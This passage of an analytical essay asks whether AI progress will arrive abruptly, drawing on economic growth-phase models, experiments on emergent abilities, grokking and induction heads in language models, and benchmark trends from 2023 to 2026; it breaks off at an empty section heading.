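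Hanson's preferred model includes a parameter for how abruptly one growth mode replaces another. The switch to farming was sharp, which he attributes to farmers and foragers competing for the same land and labor. The switch to industry was smoother because the two modes helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm equipment. By the same reasoning, AI that replaces human workers would bring a sharper change than AI that makes them more productive.

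That model has since failed a test. It predicted that the industrial mode, with its doubling time of 6.3 years, would overtake the older one in 2020. Growth should then have been about halfway between the two modes' rates, or roughly 5.5 percent a year, but actual growth is just under 3 percent. Hanson's simpler model, which adds up four exponential curves, did better on an earlier test. Fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, and output grew 37-fold.

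Hanson pictures the next transition as a rising sea of machine ability flooding a landscape of human tasks. If many tasks lie at nearly the same height, a small further rise floods all of them. He expects such a plateau if the cheapest intelligent machines are computer copies of human brains, because their strengths and weaknesses would match ours. Today's AI has very different strengths from people, which makes the plateau less likely. Hanson also thinks robots that are well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate us, so he does not forecast a takeover even though he forecasts extreme growth.

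### Erdil's calculation

In *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay entered in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecaster Ege Erdil used Hanson's figures to estimate when the industrial phase will end. The foraging phase lasted 8.9 doublings of output, the farming phase 7.5, and the industrial phase has lasted about 10 so far.

His main model assumes that a phase is equally likely to end during any doubling, however long it has already lasted. Nobody knows this rate, so Erdil starts from a standard prior that favors no particular scale and updates it on the record. The three phases add up to 26.4 doublings (8.9 + 7.5 + 10), during which two phases ended. The chance that the present phase lasts at least d more doublings is then

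P = (26.4 / (26.4 + d))²

The exponent is 2 because two phases have ended. For two more doublings, P is (26.4/28.4)², or about 86 percent, so there is about a 14 percent chance that the phase ends within two doublings, which would take 40 to 50 years at recent growth rates. That chance reaches 50 percent only after about 11 more doublings, which would take more than two centuries.

A chance of 14 percent means odds of about one to six. Raising it to 50 percent would require evidence six times as likely to appear if the end is near as if it isn't. Erdil thought the evidence from AI fell far short of that. He also gave AI a 65 percent chance of causing the next transition, if one came within about a hundred years. He went no higher because an unforeseen technology might cause it instead. He notes that industry was not growing unusually fast in 1400, so nobody would have picked it as the next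 source of growth.

Adding Hanson's earlier and more speculative era, in which animal brains doubled in size about 16 times, barely changes Erdil's estimate, which becomes 13 percent. The assumed distribution of phase lengths matters more. Erdil also tried one that allows for extremely long phases, which gives a chance of about 5 percent, so even odds would require evidence favoring an early end by a factor of about 20. He trusts this version less because it gives too much weight to phases of thousands of doublings, which are probably physically impossible.

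The most important assumption is that a phase never gets "old", meaning that a transition doesn't become more likely the longer the phase lasts. Hanson wrote, from the same figures, that we seem "already overdue" for a transition, since the current phase has lasted ten doublings and the earlier two lasted nine and seven. He assumed that phases have a typical length, which Erdil's main model rules out. Two completed phases are far too few to show which assumption is right. In any case, a factor of six is small enough that detailed evidence about AI could easily outweigh Erdil's starting point. He was writing in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT.

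### Two jumps or one smooth curve

Calling these periods "phases" suggests that they began for the same reason, as different ponds freeze for the same reason, but nobody has shown this. Farming spread because people domesticated plants and animals, and industry depended on machines, fuel and science. Roodman, an economist who models long-run growth, objects that Hanson's sum of curves, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every later revolution existed from the very beginning. An industrial sector that doubled every 15 years would have been more than 10¹³² times smaller in 4700 BC than in 1903, far too small to correspond to anything real. The curves can only describe growth after each mode had started, and they don't explain why it started.

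Hyperbolic growth is a rival description without separate phases. In this model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Here Y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with output. If B is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If B is one, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Doublings that take 100 years, then 50, then 25 and so on fit into 200 years, so output reaches infinity at a definite date. The Industrial Revolution would then be part of one accelerating curve with no threshold.

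The usual explanation for earlier accelerations in economic growth, from the economist Michael Kremer, is that more people have more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu argues that AI could restart this loop because the number of computers can grow much faster than the number of people. Clancy replies that electricity and computers also transformed daily life, yet American growth stayed near 2 percent a year. He adds that economists don't usually attribute the earlier accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence.

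Hyperbolic forecasts have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated world population to infinity on November 13, 2026. Population growth slowed soon afterward because richer families had fewer children. Davidson (2021) says in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this demographic change can explain why growth accelerated for 10,000 years and then held steady in the leading economies for 150 years. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population followed a hyperbola only from about 1700. Before that, it grew exponentially at first and then gradually faster. His curve therefore changes form around the time Hanson's industrial transition began.

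Roodman (2020) added random variation to the hyperbolic model and estimated 2047 as the median year in which output would become infinite. Roodman (2026) gives the same year. Most of the historical data lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Only a fifth should fall in that range if the model has the right amount of randomness, so its predicted ranges are probably too wide. The model also fits badly where the data are best, in the surge of the 19th century and the steady growth of recent decades.

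A rough calculation shows how much the recent slowdown matters. Ignoring randomness, the time until output becomes infinite is 1/(B × growth rate). Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so an explosion in 2047 would require output to be growing by 6.5 percent a year in 2019. At the actual rate of about 3 percent, the explosion would come around 2080, even if growth started accelerating again immediately.

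In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel examined the older data and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's figures are also weak. He calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias.

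Small errors in such data can make an acceleration appear or disappear. Suppose that population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At that pace, population would have grown about 13,000-fold between 10,000 BC and the year 0, which is implausibly large, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, steady growth implies a 100-fold increase over the earlier period, which is quite plausible.

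Garfinkel thinks a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. In the discussion of his essay, he summarizes the historian Robert Allen's account of how that change could have happened. Growing trade made English wages unusually high, while English coal was unusually cheap. Machines that burned fuel to save labor therefore paid for themselves in England but not elsewhere, and the profits supported further invention. This is a cost crossover followed by feedback, which is close to what many people expect from AI.

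In a long reply to Garfinkel, the writer, evidently Christiano, defends the view that growth accelerated continuously. He argues that a model with three separate phases fits the data after 1500 badly, even though its additional adjustable numbers should make it fit better. He accepts that farming might have caused a real break, because people can multiply the food they grow but not wild food. But he argues that historians offer so many causes for industrialization that a sudden change would have required many of them to shift together. Estimates for Britain support him on this point. Output there grew by about 0.6 percent a year between the late 15th century and 1781, already several times the usual rate for a farming society, and by about 2 percent a year afterward.

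The case for a threshold is therefore stronger for farming than for industry, although the data on farming are much worse. In the same discussion, Roodman points out that a series of ever-faster phases leads toward infinite growth, just as a smooth hyperbola does, so choosing the smooth curve wouldn't make the forecast any less extreme.

### How long the transitions took

Both transitions were quick by the standards of their time. The switch to farming took about 1 percent of the previous doubling time of output, and the switch to industry took a little under a quarter. At the same fractions of today's 25-year doubling time, a new transition would take three months or about six years. But transitions need not shrink in proportion to doubling times. Farming spread only as fast as farmers could raise children and clear land, and an AI transition would have its own limits, such as the time needed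 to build factories and power plants.

The transitions took centuries, and even the shorter one left people time to respond. Britain appointed its first factory inspectors in 1833, about sixty years after Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford. If a transition took six years, a government that slow would not act until long after it ended.

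## Experiments on sudden changes in trained AI models

Researchers can train a small AI model hundreds of times and change one thing each time, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution or the Industrial Revolution. Most of these experiments use language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The control variable is the size of the model, the amount or type of training data, or the length of training. The outcome variable is a test score or a measurement of the model's internal workings. Researchers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and test them to see when an ability appeared.

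The standard measure of overall progress is the loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the token that comes next. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, and developers can forecast it before they train a larger model, but specific abilities are often harder to predict.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. According to Hong and Hong's summary, the study compared several families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on tasks such as arithmetic and translation. Scores stayed flat over a wide range of sizes and then rose steeply. The graphs used a logarithmic axis for model size, so even a steep rise could cover a tenfold increase in size.

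A steep rise in a model's score is not enough to show that it has gained a new ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that the model might have memorized the answers or found a shortcut. A flat score can also mislead. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), an average score may stay flat because the model is getting better at some questions and worse at others.

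### The scoring critique

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that all-or-nothing scoring could create the jumps. If a problem takes n steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability pⁿ. For a 50-step problem, raising the accuracy per step from 90 to 99 percent raises the chance of a fully correct answer from about 0.5 percent to about 60 percent.

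| Accuracy per step | 10-step answer | 50-step answer | 200-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost never |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The apparent threshold depends on the length of the problem. A model gets half its answers right when the number of steps is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, which is 7 steps at 90 percent accuracy per step and 69 steps at 99 percent. Cutting the error rate to a tenth always makes this number about ten times as large. A test containing only 50-step problems would still show a jump, even though nothing special happens at that length.

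*Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the jump looks sharper when researchers compare only a few model sizes. The jump might also take a long time. If each tenfold increase in computing power halved the error rate, going from 90 to 99 percent accuracy per step would require about 2,100 times as much computing power.

Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored the tasks with measures that change continuously, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, and most of the jumps disappeared. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites the Schaeffer group's finding that 8 percent of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still showed a jump.

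### When only a complete answer is useful

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) object to the critique that sudden jumps result from the choice of measure, saying that the measure people care about "may be fundamentally discontinuous". For example, a computer program with one wrong line in fifty may not run at all. In such cases, a model's usefulness really does jump when its accuracy passes a threshold.

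The critique still matters for prediction, because someone who knew a model's accuracy on each step could forecast the jump. This works for long multiplication, where the steps are obvious. It is much harder for running a company, because nobody has a list of the steps or a way to score each one.

The formula also assumes that every error is final. If a model with 98 percent accuracy per step corrects half its errors, its effective accuracy is 99 percent, and its success rate on 50-step answers rises from 36 to 60 percent. Being able to check answers easily helps even more. A model that succeeds 0.5 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. A programmer can run 100 attempts against a set of tests and keep one that passes, so the threshold is much less sharp for programming than for surgery.

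All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Besides accuracy, it used the probability the model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. All three measures began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues also found thresholds with a continuous measure on MMLU and a common-sense test.

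Some of these jumps have a mundane cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump on MMLU to models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Until a model can do that, its score may not reflect knowledge it already has. A little practice with the format can make this small overhang show up in the score.

### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) studied small networks learning simple operations. A typical task is arithmetic on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers train the network on some of the sums and test it on the rest. It soon gets all the training sums right but does no better than chance on the others. Much later, its score on the unseen sums can rise sharply to 100 percent. This delayed generalization, called grokking, takes more training when the network has fewer examples.

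In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network does arithmetic. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI, the finished network used trigonometry, in effect adding angles on a circle. Knowing this let Nanda's team measure how much of the mechanism was already present in earlier checkpoints. It had developed gradually while the network still relied on memorized answers. The test score jumped only when the mechanism was complete and the network discarded those answers.

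The measurements gave early signs of the sudden change, much as a thermometer shows that supercooled water is below its freezing point while it is still liquid. But the researchers could design them only because they had already seen the finished mechanism.

The usual explanation for grokking is that training penalizes large parameter values, and the general rule needs smaller ones than a memorized table does. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, controlling the size of the starting parameter values is enough to do either. The long delay in learning arithmetic is therefore avoidable. Barez and colleagues also warn that the numbers from these experiments may not carry over to large language models, which train on far more data and usually make fewer passes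 over it.

### Induction heads

Language models contain attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to use for a prediction. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Captain Okafor", the head predicts "Okafor" the next time "Captain" appears. An induction head normally relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that links each token to the one before it.

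In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in their models during a short stretch of training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. To measure how well a model used earlier text, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. This measure improved sharply during the same stretch, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

Two changes that happen at the same time may not be cause and effect, so the team altered the models' design to make induction heads easier to form. Single-layer models, which normally never learn to use context this way, then learned to, and deeper models learned it earlier. This is good evidence that the heads cause the improvement, but it doesn't show that each head forms suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe a later experiment in which many heads developed gradually and their combined effect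 produced the sharp change.

Induction heads also form at a predictable time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The formula predicts U, the number of training updates before induction heads appear, from B, the number of passages the model sees per update, and C, the length of each passage in tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, it gives about 2,800 updates for batches of 16 and about 780 for batches of 512. The larger batches need fewer updates but about nine times as many tokens. Predicted and observed timings had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Induction heads never formed when passages were 16 tokens or shorter. The control variable here is the training data,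 so a forecaster who tracked only model size would miss the threshold.

### A claimed phase transition in a small model

Hong and Hong looked for a phase transition in a language model with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare for up to 600 epochs, or passes over the text, and repeated this five times with different random starting points. At each checkpoint, the model generated 30,000 tokens, each a single character. The researchers counted a generated word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

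Hong and Hong report an abrupt reorganization between epochs 230 and 250. The average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, as fragments like "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". The loss showed nothing unusual. They argue that the reorganization can't be an artifact of scoring, because several continuous measures changed together.

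Their main measure doesn't support this well. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and calculated D, the variance of the counts divided by their mean. D is 1 for randomly scattered events (a Poisson distribution) and lower for more regular ones. For correct words D started near 1 and fell, while for incorrect words it started low and rose toward 1. They interpret this as a change from scattered successes to orderly use of words.

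But a window of 21 words can contain at most 21 correct ones. If each word is independently correct with probability q, the number of correct words has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the mean gives D = 1 − q for correct words, and the same calculation gives D = q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, D falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. A smooth improvement in spelling would therefore produce the same flip without any reorganization. Judging whole words as right or wrong also reintroduces all-or-nothing scoring, since "yo" counts as an error until the model adds the "u".

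The reported dip and recovery around epoch 250 would need a further explanation, such as a brief increase in errors. The timing is also unclear because the paper describes step 300 as still "approaching" the transition. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they used only one design and one dataset and did not examine the model's internal workings.

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examined the internals of a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was released for research. Two internal measures jumped together between training steps 256 and 512, and a third changed without a jump. But the length of training doubled between those two checkpoints, so a steady change over the 256 steps would look the same.

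Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" more loosely, for any qualitative shift in behavior or internal structure, whether or not it is discontinuous. They accept that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps, but not all, because some appear in continuous measures and within single training runs. Researchers do not yet know which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in the underlying mechanism.

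### Identical models with different luck

Training begins with random numbers, which are set by a random seed. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 copies of each of several small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the seed, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the copies split into a group that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and a group that mostly failed. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

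Suppose that successful copies of a model score 90 percent and failed copies score zero. If increasing the model's size raises the share of successful copies from 40 to 60 percent, the average score rises from 36 to 54 percent, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90 percent. Researchers who train only one model of each size could easily mistake this change in the odds of success for a threshold.

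Some changes in the experiment were gradual, but successful copies first appeared suddenly, when the models reached three layers or, with depth held fixed, two attention heads per layer. Smaller models apparently lacked the capacity to learn the method. Most copies succeeded only at larger sizes, so the real threshold came earlier than the visible jump. The copies still fell into successful and unsuccessful groups under a continuous measure, so the scoring method alone can't explain the split.

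Zhao and colleagues then made 80 copies of a language model with 500 million parameters, reset the final layers of each to random values and retrained them. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the training data, nearly all copies scored close to zero. At 10 percent they split into two groups, and above 20 percent they all did about as well as random guessing or better. A model three times as large reached that level consistently at 10 percent.

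Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that chance played a similar role in ordinary training. They compared ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability that models gave to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints.

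To find the cause, the researchers copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain, so the rest of the ability was already in place. This is a small version of the overhang test suggested by supercooled water. However, the two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the experiment doesn't show that the rest of the ability had been in place for long.

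Luck has less effect on broad measures of performance. *PolyPythias* (2025), which also compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, found training largely stable, with some exceptions. A developer who trains one very large model can therefore be fairly confident about its average performance, but less confident about a skill near its threshold.

### Predicting the jump

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when larger models would acquire an ability by fine-tuning smaller ones, which means training them further on examples of the task. With more examples, weaker models began to succeed. The researchers measured how the number of examples changed the point at which models began to succeed, then extrapolated to models that see only a few examples in their instructions. In some cases, this correctly predicted that point for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

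The team already knew the answers for its four main tests, and a factor of four is small compared with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Their equation also has a threshold but no jump, because the score stays flat until the loss falls to a certain level and then rises in a straight line.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a model would suddenly gain an ability during a single training run. He trained 30 small models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. They learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The attention head that links each token to the one before it formed earlier, so Howe used its formation as a warning sign. Copying emerged a median of 975 steps later. The best warning based on the loss came only 50 steps ahead, and the models' slight early improvement at copying did not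 help predict the timing.

Howe then fixed his rule in advance and tested it on new models. His predicted intervals, each 300 steps wide, contained the jump in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. But when he designed a language in which the early head was useful for something else, the rule gave false alarms in all ten runs where copying could never develop. Requiring a second signal from the model's behavior removed these false alarms.

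Halving the learning rate, the size of each training update, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the jump. Howe found that the alarm usually came about 84 percent of the way to the jump. If that proportion held for a dangerous ability that appeared at the end of a three-month training run, developers would have about two weeks' warning.

These findings come from a single-author preprint about small models and need independent confirmation. The method also requires knowing which component comes before the ability. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence for early warnings comes from looking back at completed training runs, and they say that forecasting of broader abilities that matter for safety is underdeveloped.

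### From single skills to AI as a whole

The experiments establish that a model can learn a single skill abruptly, and they show how its overall loss can still fall smoothly. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, a network learned 16 rules, each for determining whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. It learned the rules abruptly and at different times, so its overall loss fell in visible steps. If all the rules matter equally, each accounts for about 6 percent of the total. With 10,000 equally important skills, each would account for 0.01 percent, and the curve would look smooth because the steps would be too small to see. Barez and colleagues describe a theory that explains the smooth loss of language models in this way, with skills appearing at different times because some are more common in the data.

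Averaging over many skills smooths out sudden jumps only if the skills arrive at different times. If many of them depend on one missing component, they can improve together. Induction heads are an example, because they help a model use earlier text, which is useful for many tasks. But they form so early in training that users never see a modern language model without them.

The effect of adding up skills also depends on whether each skill is useful by itself. Suppose every job requires ten skills, chosen at random from a large pool. A model with 80 percent of the skills could do about 11 percent of the jobs (0.8¹⁰), one with 90 percent could do 35 percent, and one with 99 percent could do 90 percent. As a model gained the last skills, the share of jobs it could do would rise much faster than its share of skills. That rise could still take a long time, since the last skills may be rare ones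 that models learn slowly.

These experiments all measure test scores, losses and internal patterns, not effects on the world. A jump during training happens before anyone outside the laboratory can use the model, so customers see only the difference between one release and the next. An abrupt gain is a more immediate problem for developers, because a safety test halfway through training may miss an ability that the finished model has.

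## AI progress from 2023 to 2026 measured against its trend

AI Impacts measured jumps in ships and explosives by how many years of past progress each jump equaled, and the same method works on AI. The broadest measure with a few years of data is the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. It combines results from more than fifty tests into one score per model.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which puts the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on a single scale. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never given the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI data, Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and sets the other scores relative to those two. Only the differences between scores are meaningful,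 and older scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates.

### The jump of September 2024

In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 in June 2024. The record had risen by 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 135.8. It was one of the first reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. The release came 0.23 years after the previous record, so the size of the jump is

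J = (135.8 − 130.0)/3.0 − 0.23 = 1.7 years

An earlier edition of the index gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and o1-preview 135.9. With those scores, the past rate is 3.3 points a year and the jump equals about 1.6 years of progress at that rate. OpenAI released a smaller model, o1-mini, on the same day as o1-preview, and using its score of 136.6 would make the jump 2.0 years.

o1-preview would have needed a score of about 161 to reach AI Impacts' ten-year mark for a large jump, and no model scored that high until April 2026. If the full version of o1, which scored 142.7 that December, is treated as part of the same advance, the record gained 3.7 years on its old trend from June to December, slightly less than the four-year jump in chess ratings in 2008.

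The answer depends heavily on which past trend one extends.

| Past trend | Points a year | Size of o1-preview's jump |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 | 1.7 years |
| December 2021 to April 2024 | About 8 | 0.5 years |
| February to June 2024 | 11.4 | 0.3 years |

The figure of 8 points comes from Epoch AI's longer series. That trend is steeper because it includes the arrival of GPT-4, which scored 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain, so the size of GPT-4's jump is uncertain too. The top score barely rose in the year after GPT-4, then rose by 3.5 points in under four months. A trend line that starts with GPT-4 includes that lull, which makes the progress after it look more abrupt.

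The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's score is at the bottom of that range, o1-preview's jump shrinks to about seven months. If it is at the top, there was no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the jump can't be calculated because the formula divides by zero.

A more reliable measure of the jump is how long models without the new method took to catch up. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, matched o1-preview's score in February 2025, five months after o1-preview's release. Google may have learned something from reasoning models by then, so the real lead could have been longer, but a lead anywhere near ten years is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

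### A steeper slope

An increase in a trend's slope soon matters more than a one-time jump, because its effect keeps growing. According to Epoch's table, the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, while the best non-reasoning models have gained 6 a year. Within nine months, that difference of 8 points a year adds up to more than o1-preview's jump.

Epoch AI estimates that growth in the index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, to about 15 points a year. That is five months before o1-preview was released, so reasoning models can't fully explain the change unless the date is slightly off, which is quite possible because the estimate relies on so few records.

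Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability. Each time, it fitted the curves to earlier data only and checked how well they predicted the following six months. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

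But several smoothly bending curves fit almost as well, so we can't tell from the data whether AI progress sped up suddenly in 2024 or had been accelerating all along. On the fourth measure, a set of programming puzzles called WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Models get five attempts and no outside tools on WeirdML, which is not what developers have been training for, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. That makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work without checkable answers.

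Even so, faster progress has put AI far ahead of its old trend. At 3.0 points a year from June 2024, the record would have reached 150 in early 2031, and at 8 points a year it would have done so at the end of 2026. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. AI Impacts' count of jumps would leave out most of this gain, because no single release accounts for it.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks to determine each task's length, then has models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's results and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

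The longest time horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. METR originally estimated that it doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, or sevenfold growth a year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend. Epoch also finds a 40 percent speed-up in the horizons, in October 2024. On a logarithmic scale the horizons, like the index, bend upward but show no leap comparable to the atomic bomb.

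METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that the model fails. When a model passes nearly every task in the set, the estimate has to extrapolate beyond the data, and a horizon of 20 hours is hard to distinguish from one of 60. The measure therefore can't reliably show whether a new jump has occurred now that models have reached this range.

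A success rate of one half is also lower than most employers would accept. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50 percent horizon is 16 hours, its 80 percent horizon is about 5 hours and its 99 percent horizon is 14 minutes. All three horizons grow at the same rate, but when AI can do a day's work depends on the success rate the job requires.

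The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the trend is misleading. Tests that a computer can mark need tasks with clear success and failure, and real work is messier. He compared the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. This record covers only four months at one company, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. But the staff-use data are closer to measuring what people want from AI, and AI Impacts found that such measures jump less often than technical ones.

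### From near zero to near full marks

Scores on single tests look far more dramatic. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, which people manage every time. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 percent when the test launched in March 2026. By July the record was 30 percent, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026.

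Both comparisons have caveats. The early FrontierMath score was on the original 50 problems, and the later one was on a corrected set of 43, after Epoch had found many errors. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it can remember. With features that OpenAI had designed to manage memory, the same model scored 99.9 percent on the same day. Better memory management thus let the model use ability it already had, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an AI held back by its memory, although this was only one test.

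The years-of-past-progress test can't be applied to either benchmark in any useful way, because neither existed long enough to have a past trend. A smooth general trend can produce steps like these anyway. Epoch's method assumes that a model's chance of answering a question is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the question and a the steepness of the curve. The chance is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. Well below that point extra ability hardly helps, and well above it there is little left to gain.

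The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports three Tier 4 scores that can be compared with the index. As a rough illustration, one can treat the whole tier as a single question with a = 0.4 and b = 156.

| Model | Index | Score by the formula | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 8% | Below 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 74% | About 75% |
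| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 93% | 88% |

The match proves little, because a formula with two adjustable numbers should fit three scores fairly well, and FrontierMath is itself one of the tests in the index. But the formula does show how the step arises. With these values, a score rises from 10 to 90 percent when ability rises by 11 points, which takes a little over nine months at 14 points a year. At the 3.0 points a year of 2023 and early 2024, it would have taken more than three and a half years, and few people would have called it sudden.

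Test designers add to the effect by choosing problems that current models can't solve, since they would learn little from an easy test. Every new benchmark therefore starts on the flat part of the curve, and the date when scores jump depends on how hard the designers made the test. Giving no partial credit for long answers makes the curve even steeper.

The general trend may not explain all of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had an index score of 155.0 and got 0.5 percent, while Claude Opus 5, at 161.6, got 30 percent. A rise that large requires a steepness of 0.67 in the formula, compared with 0.4 for the mathematics problems. The environments may be unusually similar in difficulty. Developers may also have made progress on this kind of task in particular once there was a public test of it.

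A sudden jump on one benchmark would matter much more if the world's work resembled that benchmark, as it would if Hanson's plateau of similarly difficult tasks existed. We can't tell from a benchmark whether the plateau exists, because its designers chose problems that are about equally hard.

### The autumn of 2026

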